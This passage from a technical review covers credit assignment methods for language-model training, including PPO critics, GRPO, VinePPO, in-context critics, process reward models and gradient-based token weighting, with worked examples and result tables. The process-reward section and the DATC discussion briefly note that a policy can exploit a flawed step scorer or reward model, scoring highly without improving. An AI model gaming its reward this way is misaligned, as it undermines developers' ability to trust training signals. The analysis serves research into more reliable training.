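This is the SFT gradient multiplied by $1.1\,\pi(v)$ when $b = -0.1$. If the demonstration continues with "cat", which the model gives a probability of 0.659, the update is 0.72 times as large as in SFT. If it continues with "car", which has a probability of 0.099, the update is only 0.11 times as large. OTR therefore makes much smaller updates than SFT on demonstration tokens to which the model gives a low probability.

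The full method samples at a temperature of 1.3, so the formula is only approximate for $b = -0.1$. With $b = 0$, OTR is on average exactly a reweighted form of SFT at any temperature. That version scored 45.58% on mathematics with Qwen3-4B, compared with 45.61% for the full method and 36.98% for SFT. With Qwen2.5-3B, it achieved about two thirds of the full method's gain over SFT. Most of the benefit seems to come from giving less weight to unlikely tokens. Since every token follows text from the demonstration, OTR can't teach a model to continue from its own mistakes.

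### What models forget

Training a model on text it didn't write can damage abilities unrelated to the task. In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on mathematics and other tasks. SFT used solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, while reinforcement learning gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. They also tested a new method, trajectory-mixed supervision (TMS), which runs ordinary SFT once, saves ten versions of the model during training, and samples answers to the training prompts from each version. A fresh copy of the original model then trains on a mixture of 75% sampled answers and 25% original solutions.

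The table gives accuracy on MATH, one of the training tasks, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that training never used.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | Qwen2.5-3B, ARC | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Llama-3.1-8B, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 80.5 | 46.0 | 84.1 |
| SFT | 80.3 | 42.7 | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| SFT on the original model's answers | 77.4 | 51.8 | 60.4 | 64.2 |
| SFT on the final SFT model's answers | 79.6 | 45.2 | 63.1 | 60.8 |
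| REINFORCE | 78.2 | 78.6 | 61.8 | 82.1 |
| GRPO | 81.5 | 80.2 | 65.4 | 83.8 |
| TMS | 81.1 | 79.2 | 64.9 | 83.1 |

Models improved by similar amounts in mathematics with SFT and reinforcement learning, but their scores on the science questions fell by 30 to 38 points after SFT and by at most 2 after reinforcement learning. Models trained with TMS lost almost as little as those trained with reinforcement learning, although all the TMS training text was fixed before the final run began. If this result holds up, a model doesn't need to train on newly sampled responses to keep its other abilities.

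The middle rows make it harder to say why TMS works. Its answers come from versions of the model between the original and the end of SFT, yet training on answers from either endpoint alone caused severe forgetting. Khan and colleagues credit the mixture of answers from different versions. If the original model's answers are unfiltered random samples, training that model on them should barely change it, because the average gradient is zero. The 29-point drop on ARC suggests that another detail, such as how the team generated the answers or how long it trained the model, had a large effect.

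Khan and colleagues argue that SFT eventually harms a model's general abilities because it keeps pulling the model towards fixed solutions after the model has developed its own. In a run with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss on held-out solutions fell until update 1,000 and then rose. But accuracy on ARC had already dropped from 66.9% to 52.3% by then, and it fell only another 7 points by update 5,000. About two thirds of the forgetting therefore happened while the held-out loss was still falling.

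Distance from the original model is a more promising explanation. Across the methods, those with a larger KL divergence from the original forgot more. The mathematics suggests why reinforcement learning moves less. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$, and let $q$ be any distribution that contains only correct responses. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid \text{correct})\big) - \log p$$

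The nearest distribution that always solves the problem is the model's own distribution with the failures removed, at a divergence of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the model's success rate. For a problem that the model solves 62% of the time, that is 0.48. A teacher that diverges from the model by 0.1 per token diverges by 30 over a 300-token solution. Training on the model's own successes aims for the nearest policy that solves the task, while imitating a teacher may require a much larger change. However, this calculation covers only the training problems, and a small change there doesn't guarantee a small change elsewhere.

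### On-policy distillation

In most of these comparisons, the method that samples responses also gives each response a single score. On-policy distillation separates the two. A student model writes a response, and a stronger teacher model reads it and computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training then makes the student's probabilities more like the teacher's. A common form of the objective is

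$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Distillation on the student's own samples is a version of DAgger if training treats the sampled text as fixed and differentiates only the divergences between student and teacher. The rollouts provide the situations the learner reaches, and the teacher is the expert that provides training targets for them. In ordinary distillation, the student learns from text the teacher wrote and gets no feedback on its own mistakes.

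Each position has its own target, so training doesn't have to wait for a final score. Suppose the student gives "cat", "ball" and "car" probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099, while the teacher gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The derivatives of the divergence with respect to the student's three logits are 0.24, −0.16 and −0.08, so training lowers the logit for "cat" and raises the other two. The calculation uses all three probabilities and gives the same result whichever token the student sampled.

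The 100-token example shows how much this can help. The reward in that example equals the first token, and giving every token equal credit, with a baseline, made the squared noise 99 times the squared signal. Suppose a teacher writes a 1 first with probability 0.99 and chooses the other tokens at random, as the student does. The divergence is 1.61 at the first position and zero at the other 99. Every rollout then gives the first logit the same correct update and leaves the others unchanged. This removes the credit assignment problem, even though the student still learns from sampled responses.

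Part of the credit assignment problem returns if developers want the exact gradient of the objective. An early token can lead to text on which the student and teacher disagree, so the token's full gradient includes the divergences at all later positions. Ignoring those later divergences doesn't change the optimum if the student can match the teacher perfectly. If it can't, training on each token's loss separately can lead to a worse policy than the best one available, as Rohatgi and colleagues proved for next-token training in general.

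The method also needs a teacher that already performs the task well and whose token probabilities are available. Comparing whole distributions is straightforward only if both models use the same vocabulary. The teacher's probabilities may be a poor guide after mistakes it would never make, and a student that copies the teacher closely can't do much better than it. Every update still requires the student to generate text one token at a time. The teacher can then score all positions in parallel, but this takes a lot of compute if the teacher is large. The choice of gradient estimator also matters. Tang and Munos found that their student made little progress with K3 in the loss.

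## Experiments that give tokens different credit

To give tokens different credit, a method needs more information than a single score for the whole response. The extra information can come from a network that predicts how unfinished text will turn out, from other responses to the same prompt, from labels on individual steps, or from inside the reward model.

### PPO's critic

PPO, the algorithm in the original RLHF recipe, trains a second network alongside the policy, called a critic, which predicts the value of the text so far. The critic usually starts as a copy of the SFT model or the reward model, with an output layer that produces one number at each position. Training reduces the squared difference between each prediction and the reward the response eventually received.

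Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) turns these predictions into advantages. Let $v_t$ be the critic's prediction after $t$ tokens, with $v_0$ for the prompt alone, and let $v_n$ be the actual reward $R$ of the finished response. Without discounting or a KL penalty,

$$\delta_t = v_t - v_{t-1}, \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{n-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

$\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$, a token's advantage is the change in the prediction when the model writes that token. At $\lambda = 1$, the later predictions cancel and leave $R - v_{t-1}$, the actual reward minus a baseline. This estimate is right on average even if the critic is poor, but it includes the noise of everything after the token.

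The failed solution to 17 × 6 shows the trade-off. The true values were 0.60 for the prompt, 0.90 after the opening step and 0.95 after the next one, and the final reward was 0. Suppose a faulty critic predicts 0.40 instead of 0.90 after the opening step. If each step counts as one position, the advantages are:

| Step | Accurate critic, $\lambda=0$ | Accurate, $\lambda=0.5$ | Accurate, $\lambda=1$ | Faulty critic, $\lambda=0$ | Faulty, $\lambda=1$ |
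|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 6 + 7 × 6 | +0.30 | +0.09 | −0.60 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| 60 + 42 | +0.05 | −0.43 | −0.90 | +0.55 | −0.40 |
| 112 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 |

At $\lambda = 0$, the faulty critic penalises a good opening step every time the model uses it, and more rollouts don't help unless the critic improves. At $\lambda = 1$, the opening step gets −0.60 in this solution, but its average over many solutions is still the correct +0.30.

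In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.95 to 1 and found that 1 worked best. To measure the critic's accuracy, they trained DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, and estimated the true value after each step by sampling 256 continuations. The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of that estimate started low and rose to about 65% during training. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point. For most of training, the critic gave the best step the highest value about as often as a random choice would.

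The critics in these experiments had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, which normally indicates good training. Explained variance is the share of the variation in true values that the critic's predictions account for, and it can be high even if the critic can't rank steps. Suppose half the problems have an average value of 0.9 and half have 0.1, and individual steps move the value up or down by 0.1. Differences between problems then account for 94% of the variance, so a critic that could only tell easy problems from hard ones would have an explained variance of 0.94.

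### Comparing whole responses

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) don't use a critic. Both sample a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and compare their rewards:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j, \qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in response $i$ receives the same advantage. For a group of four responses that each earn 1 or 0:

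| Rewards in the group | RLOO, success | RLOO, failure | GRPO, success | GRPO, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.00 | −0.33 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.67 | −0.67 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.33 | −1.00 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Because GRPO's mean includes the response's own reward, $R_i - \mu$ in a group of four is three quarters of the RLOO advantage, which changes only the step size. Dividing by $\sigma$ matters more because $\sigma$ differs between problems. It is largest when half the responses succeed, so GRPO gives relatively more weight than RLOO to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves.

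The comparison shows how hard a prompt is for the model but not which tokens mattered. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that these simpler methods do as well as PPO because PPO's critic, which they leave out, contributes little.

### Restarting from the middle of a response

VinePPO keeps the rest of PPO but replaces the critic with direct measurement. It splits a solution into steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation. At the end of each step, it feeds the text so far back into the model, samples $K$ continuations $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$ and averages their rewards:

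$$\hat V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)$$

The advantage of a step is the change in $\hat V$ from the start of the step to its end, and every token in the step gets this same advantage. Training uses the continuations only to estimate values. These estimates are right on average for any $K$, and a larger $K$ makes them less noisy.

In one of the paper's examples, the model finds the vertex of a parabola in eight steps. The two steps that complete the square have advantages of 0.2 and 0.5, and the other six have advantages of zero. In another example, two routine steps in adding fractions have advantages of −0.3 and +0.4, although neither contains an error or an important idea. Noise could explain these numbers, because with the default of nine continuations, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of up to 0.24.

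VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the 256-sample values 70–90% of the time, partly because many steps have values close to 0 or 1, where nine continuations nearly always have the same outcome. If a step's value is exactly 0.5, nine continuations can't give an estimate within 0.05, because the closest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9.

The experiments trained DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of primary-school math problems. A program scored each solution 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO, RLOO and two methods that fine-tune a model on its own responses. Its lead was larger on MATH, where PPO reached 42.8% with DeepSeekMath 7B.

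| Model | PPO, seconds per update | VinePPO, seconds per update | Reduction in updates to match PPO's best accuracy | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

The figures for the larger model are consistent. For the smaller one, the average update times imply a speedup of about 1.9 times rather than 3.0, so the updates before that point may have been faster than average. VinePPO also saves memory because it doesn't need a critic, which takes 112 GB with its optimiser for a 7-billion-parameter model.

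The comparison with PPO is strong because the team searched for good PPO settings, including the KL penalty, batch size and sampling temperature, and then used them unchanged for VinePPO. The comparison with GRPO and RLOO is weaker because the team tuned only the KL penalty for those methods. All methods trained on 64 responses per problem, not counting VinePPO's continuations. Each update used 512 responses, so if each response has ten steps, nine continuations from each step add about 46,000 partial responses. GRPO could have used the same computation to train on many more responses, but the team did not test this. Zhang's 2026 survey found no paper that systematically tested whether a fixed amount of computation is better used for more responses or for finer credit.

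### Learning from other attempts at the same problem

A group of responses can give some information about individual tokens without any restarts. In *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Yao and Yu (2026) arrange the responses to a prompt in a tree that branches wherever two responses diverge. The value at each point is the average reward of the responses that pass through it.

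Suppose two of four responses begin with token A and two with token B, and the only response that succeeds begins with A. The value is 0.25 at the start, 0.5 after A and 0 after B, so A's advantage is +0.25 and B's is −0.25. Where the two A responses diverge, the token that leads to success gets +0.5 and the other gets −0.5. The remaining tokens get no credit.

TEMPO adds corrections based on these differences to GRPO. With Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, it learned faster than PPO and GRPO and reached higher accuracy on mathematics and medical questions, in a similar amount of time. The method is limited because sampled responses soon diverge. If two responses have a 95% chance of sharing each next token, about half of such pairs will have diverged within 14 tokens. The tree also doesn't group solutions that make the same argument in different words.

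Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* by giving the other attempts to a critic. An ordinary critic receives only the problem and the text so far, so to predict success it has to infer both the right answer and what the policy is likely to do next. The in-context critic also receives up to 31 other responses to the problem, each marked right or wrong. Their average reward indicates the value at the start of a response, and the critic can compare the current reasoning with attempts that succeeded or failed.

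The critic's input must not include the reward of the response it is judging, because the critic could then predict that reward exactly and the policy would learn nothing. When the team trained a critic with this reward in its input, its training error fell to zero, but its predictions were uncorrelated with those of the proper in-context critic.

The team trained the critics on 32 responses to each problem, all from Qwen3-1.7B. To measure the critics' accuracy, they took nine points in each of 16 responses and estimated the true value at each point from eight continuations.

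| Critic | Squared error, first third of the response | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| In-context | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The ordinary critic is a weak baseline. In the middle of responses its squared error was above 0.25, so it did worse there than a constant prediction of 0.5 would have. This poor result fits what Kazemnejad and colleagues found. The in-context critic's loss fell by about 10% each time the number of responses it read doubled.

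The team then trained the policy on 1,024 responses, each to a different problem, with the critic's predictions fixed in advance. The table shows accuracy (%) on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.5 | 72.4 | 45.6 | 80.9 |
| GRPO | 19.0 | 79.6 | 58.1 | 85.0 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, $\lambda=0.99$ | 17.3 | 78.9 | 55.1 | 83.8 |
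| PPO, in-context critic, $\lambda=0.99$ | 16.6 | 79.8 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, $\lambda=0$ | 11.5 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 80.4 |
| PPO, in-context critic, $\lambda=0$ | 29.3 | 84.7 | 70.3 | 86.9 |

At $\lambda = 0$, where training relies completely on the critic's predictions, the ordinary critic gave almost no improvement, while the in-context critic gave the best results in the table. Both critics learned from the same stored responses, so the comparison is fair. It is the clearest evidence so far that accurate token-level values can speed up learning.

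The comparison with GRPO is harder to interpret. The 1,024 responses don't include the other responses that the critic was given for each problem, or its training data. GRPO also needs at least two responses per problem, so the same number of responses covers at most half as many problems.

The better critic made little difference at $\lambda = 0.99$. Manvi and colleagues say this is because training then depends mainly on the final reward, but that can't be right for long responses, and theirs could run to 32,000 tokens. A change in value 1,000 tokens after a given token has almost no weight in that token's advantage, so most tokens' advantages still depend on the critic. A more likely reason is that $\lambda = 0.99$ spreads the credit for each change over the preceding hundred or so tokens. The experiments cover one small model, and the policy never wrote new text for the critic to judge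 during training, so they don't show whether a policy would learn to exploit the critic's errors.

### Labels for individual steps

A process reward model scores each step of a response. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one on human-labelled steps in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). These labels provide information that outcome scores lack, but they are expensive and often useful for only one kind of task.

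Math-Shepherd, a method Zhang describes, samples several continuations after each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. A network then learns to predict these labels, so later training can score steps without sampling new continuations. VinePPO also evaluates steps by sampling continuations, but it samples new ones from the current policy for every update.

These labels describe the chance of success, not whether the step is correct. If a model makes an arithmetic slip but usually corrects it later, the slip gets a good label. This would be common on primary-school mathematics, where Gemma-2-9B usually recovered from inserted errors. On a very hard problem, a correct step may get a bad label because every continuation fails for some other reason. The labels also become outdated as the policy learns to complete solutions that it used to get wrong.

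A policy can learn to exploit a fixed step scorer. Suppose one solution has two steps that each score 0.9, and another has four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. Adding up the scores gives 1.8 for the sound solution and 2.8 for the one with a serious error. PURE, another method in Zhang's survey, uses the lowest step score instead of the sum, which gives the sound solution 0.9 and the flawed one 0.1. This stops good steps from outweighing an error, but adding a step can never raise the minimum, so the rule may favour very short solutions. It also doesn't help if the scorer wrongly gives a bad step a high score. VinePPO is less exposed to this problem because it credits a step only if continuations from that step earn more reward, although the final reward can still be flawed.

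### Dividing one score among tokens

Researchers have tried to divide the reward model's single score among tokens using attention weights, Shapley values and gradients.

A reward model computes the score from its state at the last token, and its attention weights show how strongly that state draws on each earlier token. One approach divides the score in proportion to these weights. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the score is 1.8, they receive 0.90, 0.54 and 0.36. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cautions that attention weights may not reflect what a token contributes. Every token also receives credit with the same sign as the score, so a bad phrase in a good response still earns a positive reward.

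Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To apply them to a response, one adds its steps one at a time in every possible order, records how much each step changes the score, and averages each step's changes. Suppose a solution contains an equation, a calculation and a polite remark, and scores 1 if it has both the equation and the calculation, and 0 otherwise. Whichever of those two steps is added later raises the score from 0 to 1. Each is added later in half the orders, so each receives 0.5. The remark never changes the score, so it receives 0. Unlike Shapley values, advantages depend on the order in which the model wrote the steps.

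With $n$ steps there are $2^n$ subsets to score, or about a million for 20 steps, so practical methods score only a sample of them. A subset may also make little sense, for instance if it keeps a calculation but leaves out the equation the calculation uses.

*SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rearranges the reasoning steps into alternative chains and measures what each step adds. It can also shorten solutions by identifying steps with zero credit. On seven benchmarks it outperformed GRPO, RLOO and VinePPO, improving accuracy by up to 11.6% and using up to 18.1% fewer tokens.

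S2T-RLHF gives credit to sentences before it gives any to tokens. Its authors argue that people judge a response by its claims and sentences. If a noisy score applies only to the whole response, dividing it very finely can amplify the noise. The method replaces each sentence with several variants and records how the reward and the sentence's embedding change. A regression on these changes gives an influence vector $v_i$, the direction in which a change of meaning raises the score fastest. With $M_{ij} = v_i \cdot v_j$, the method finds positive numbers $\beta_i$ such that

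$$u_i \beta_i = 1 \;\text{ for every sentence } i, \qquad u_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\beta_j$$

and gives sentence $i$ the share $u_i / \sum_j u_j$ of the reward. Suppose two sentences have perpendicular influence vectors with lengths 2 and 1. Then $M$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, $\beta = (0.5, 1)$ and $u = (2, 1)$. With a score of 1.8, the sentences receive 1.2 and 0.6. A small network then divides each sentence's reward among its tokens, using positive weights that add up to one. Chen and colleagues report more stable training across several datasets, while alignment with preferences stayed competitive with other methods. This supports the method as a way to stabilise training more than as a way to produce better responses.

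### Credit from reward-model gradients

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the derivatives of the reward model, which the score-function estimator does not use. Its method, DATC, changes only the size of GRPO's update for each token.

Backpropagation through the reward model shows how the score would change if the embedding at position $t$ moved towards that of each other token. A straight-through approximation turns this into a gradient $g_t$ with respect to the policy's logits. Let $k_t$ be the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to the same logits. Their product,

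$$d_t = g_t \cdot k_t$$

estimates whether making the sampled token more likely would raise the score. If the response has $T$ tokens and a GRPO advantage of $A$, position $t$ receives the advantage $A w_t$, where

$$w_t = T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{A d_s/\tau}}$$

The weights average one, and $\tau$ controls how strongly they vary.

Suppose the policy sampled "cat" where "cat", "ball" and "car" had probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The reward model's slopes towards the three embeddings are 0, 1 and −1. Subtracting the probability-weighted average slope, 0.143, and multiplying by the probabilities gives $g_t = (-0.094, 0.207, -0.113)$. For "cat", $k_t = (0.341, -0.242, -0.099)$, so $d_t = -0.07$. It is negative because raising the probability of "cat" would take some away from "ball", which has the highest slope. If $d_t$ at the only other position is +0.23, with $A = 1$ and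 $\tau = 1$, the weights are 0.85 for "cat" and 1.15 for the other token. If $A$ were −1, "cat" would get the larger weight, because making it less likely should raise the reward.

The team tested DATC on general instructions with two model families. The table shows win rates (%) against reference responses on two benchmarks of open-ended requests. The team reports ranges only for DATC, and they are standard deviations over three training runs.

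| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 37.4 | 49.6 ± 1.1 | 28.5 | 39.3 ± 1.8 |
| Qwen3-14B-Instruct | 72.8 | 73.7 ± 1.6 | 73.6 | 74.9 ± 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 9.7 | 12.6 ± 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.1 ± 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.6 | 27.1 ± 1.3 | 8.4 | 9.4 ± 0.6 |

DATC's average was higher in every case, but for Qwen3-14B-Instruct the gains were smaller than the standard deviations. The method added only 5.7–9.1% to total processor time. It requires a reward model that uses the same tokens as the policy.

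Other tests on Qwen3-14B-Base support the claim that it matters which tokens get credit. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 49.6% to 32.6%, below GRPO. When they used only the lengths of $g_t$ and $k_t$ and ignored the angle between them, it fell to 1.5%, below the 7.0% of the model before reinforcement learning. Badly chosen weights can therefore make a model worse even if their average stays the same. RED, an earlier method that gives each token the change in the reward model's score when the token is added, had a win rate of only 13.2% in the same setup. A reward model trained on finished responses may score unfinished ones poorly.

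DATC's improvement also depends on the limit on each token's weight. The team tried limits of 2, 4 and 8, which gave win rates of 41.5%, 49.6% and 46.0%, and used 4 for the main results. Choosing the best of three limits favours DATC somewhat if GRPO's settings weren't tuned similarly, but DATC beat GRPO with all three limits in this setting.

Using the reward model's gradients could make it easier for a policy to exploit the reward model's flaws. For Llama-3.1-8B-Base, the average reward model score rose from 4.6 with GRPO to 11.8 with DATC, while the AlpacaEval win rate rose by only 3 points. The two scales aren't comparable, but the reward model's score isn't independent evidence that the responses improved.

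### Matching each reward to its tokens

Some tasks have several rewards, each for a different part of the response. For a database query, one program may check the format, another whether the query runs, and a third whether it returns the right result. GRPO adds the rewards together, so a response that passes only the first check gets the same advantage as one that passes only the second. A method called GDPO calculates a separate advantage for each reward, but still gives each advantage to every token.

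Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, introduced MRTPO, which looks for the tokens that each reward concerns. It runs the model over the finished response with and without the information behind that reward, such as an error message or the correct query. At each position it measures the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two next-token distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For distance $q_t$ and average distance $\bar q$, the token's weight is

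$$w_t = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q}$$

Suppose four tokens have distances of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.7, and $\beta = 0.5$. The weights are 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 2.25. If the reward's advantage is −1, the last token, perhaps a wrong column name, receives most of the penalty. The method repeats this for every reward and adds up the results for each token.

The table shows average accuracy (%), with standard deviations over several training runs.

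| Task and model | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 67.3 ± 1.7 | 68.6 ± 0.2 |
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 73.2 ± 0.2 |
| Instructions with several constraints, Qwen3-4B | 61.4 ± 0.8 | 62.5 ± 0.3 |
| Instructions with several constraints, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 ± 0.8 | 57.4 ± 0.6 |
| Calling software tools, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67.1 ± 2.4 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |

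The gains are modest, at 0.7 to 1.6 points, and MRTPO did worse on some individual benchmarks. The gains are clearest for database queries with the larger model, where the runs varied least. MRTPO generates no extra text, but a response with 13 rewards needs 14 additional passes through the model. The weights measure how much the extra information changes the model's predictions, not how much each token affects the reward. A correct query may differ from the model's in harmless ways, and the tokens where they differ would also get large weights.

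### How well the papers test their claims

Zhang audited 42 papers on credit assignment methods for language models. They are not a random sample, so the counts describe only these papers.

| What Zhang checked | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| A matched comparison with credit for whole responses | 40 |
| Same model, data and budget for both methods | 19 fully, 21 partly, 2 not applicable |
| A test that isolates the credit mechanism | 39 |
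| The mechanism's extra cost | 21 gave a number, 2 a numerical proxy, 12 a description, 6 nothing, 1 not applicable |
| Uncertainty | 10 repeated training, 7 repeated only the evaluation, 21 reported nothing, 4 other or unclear |

Nearly all the papers compare finer credit with credit for whole responses, but fewer than half use exactly the same model, data and budget for both. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training runs. Results can vary a lot between reinforcement learning runs (GDPO's had a standard deviation of 2.4 points on tool calling), so a gain of one or two points from a single run is weak evidence. Zhang doesn't rank the methods because the models, tasks and budgets used to test them differ too much.

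The amount of evidence beyond mathematics depends on where a method gets its extra information. VinePPO and in-context value learning have been tested mainly on mathematics, where a program can check thousands of answers with little computation. TEMPO's results include medical questions, which also have known answers. DATC's tests cover open-ended requests, but they provide little evidence about estimating values from continuations because DATC doesn't do that.

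Restarting a response, as VinePPO does, also introduces noise, because feeding the text back in doesn't restore the model's exact internal state. Matteson (2026) measured this effect in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change when a program processes text all at once instead of token by token, or alongside different requests. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the response then changes.

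Matteson measured credit at tokens where the model had a close second choice. For each one, Matteson generated four continuations from the original token and four from the alternative, and took the difference in average reward as the credit. The main test, with Qwen2.5-7B on primary-school mathematics, compared restarting the model from its saved internal state with feeding the text back in, using the same random seeds. The sign of the credit differed between the two methods in 33.8% of cases. When Matteson repeated the restart from the saved state, the sign changed in 15.1%. Most of these changes were to or from zero, and complete reversals were rare, at 3.9% and 1.1% respectively.

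The changes were consistent with an average of zero, so they should largely cancel in methods that average over many tokens, such as VinePPO. They matter more for methods that select a few important tokens. Matteson selected tokens with a credit of at least 0.5 or at most -0.5. Feeding the text back in gave a selection that overlapped the original by 68%, compared with 84% for an exact repeat. With software that always adds numbers in the same order, all the differences disappeared.

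Exact restarts make the measurement repeatable, but four continuations per token are too few to make it accurate. If both tokens lead to success half the time, the estimated difference between their success rates has a standard deviation of 0.35. Reducing that to 0.05 would take 200 continuations for each token.

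## Measurements and reports from training runs

Tokens with a close second choice, like those Matteson tested, are a minority of what a model writes. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B write more than a million tokens of reasoning about competition mathematics. At every position they computed the entropy of the model's next-token distribution:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_{t,v} \log p_{t,v}$$

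Entropy is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over several. It was below 0.01 at about half the positions. In a choice between two tokens, that would be a split of about 99.9 to 0.1. Only 20% of positions had an entropy above 0.672, which would be a split of about 60 to 40. The words with the highest average entropy included "however", "since" and "suppose", which set the direction of what follows. The tokens with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas.

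### Training on a fifth of the tokens

To find out how much of the learning happens at the uncertain positions, the team trained three Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. One version of each model learned from every token, and the other learned only from the highest-entropy 20% of tokens in each batch. The table shows accuracy (%) on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and averages over six benchmarks.

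| Model | Tokens used | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average accuracy | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | all | 55.8 | 45.6 | 66.6 | 5,849 |
| Qwen3-32B | top 20% | 63.5 | 56.7 | 70.7 | 7,227 |
| Qwen3-14B | all | 45.2 | 38.1 | 61.4 | 4,752 |
| Qwen3-14B | top 20% | 50.4 | 42.9 | 64.4 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-8B | all | 33.3 | 25.4 | 53.7 | 4,022 |
| Qwen3-8B | top 20% | 34.6 | 26.3 | 54.2 | 5,508 |

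The 8-billion-parameter model did much worse when it learned only from the other 80% of tokens. The two larger models did slightly worse with the top 10% of tokens than with the top 20%.

It isn't surprising that most tokens are dispensable, because the model was nearly certain to write about half of all tokens, and those hardly affect an update. The entropy at a position also depends on the text before it, not on which token the model draws there, so the remaining gradient terms are still essentially right on average.

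The improvement in the larger models is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues think training on the uncertain tokens keeps the model exploring, because its overall entropy stayed higher. The responses also became 24% to 61% longer, so some of the gain may come from more reasoning. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the largest gain, 11 points, amounts to about three problems. The team doesn't report how much the scores would vary between training runs. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method again scored higher, but both versions scored so low that the team considers that result less convincing.

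High entropy shows where the model has a choice, but the choice may not affect the reward. A model can give "however" and "but" similar probabilities when either would lead to the same answer. In the 100-token example, every token has the same entropy, but only one affects the reward. In the DATC experiments, the version that ignored the gradients' directions, and so favoured uncertain positions, made the model worse. This suggests that uncertainty alone is a poor guide to credit, though it doesn't contradict the mathematics results, because the DATC experiments used open-ended requests and a different weighting rule.

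### What else a good score strengthens

Even when training uses only the uncertain tokens, they all share one reward, so a success strengthens choices that had nothing to do with it. Let $p$ be the share of responses with some trait, which could be a phrase, a method or a habit of checking. Let $R_1$ be the average reward of responses that have the trait and $R_0$ that of responses that don't. If a single logit $z$ sets $p$, then

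$$J = pR_1 + (1-p)R_0, \qquad \frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)(R_1 - R_0)$$

Training strengthens the trait whenever $R_1$ is larger than $R_0$, but does so slowly when the trait is rare. With a reward difference of 0.2, the gradient is 0.05 for a trait found in half of all responses and 0.0002 for a trait found in one in 1,000.

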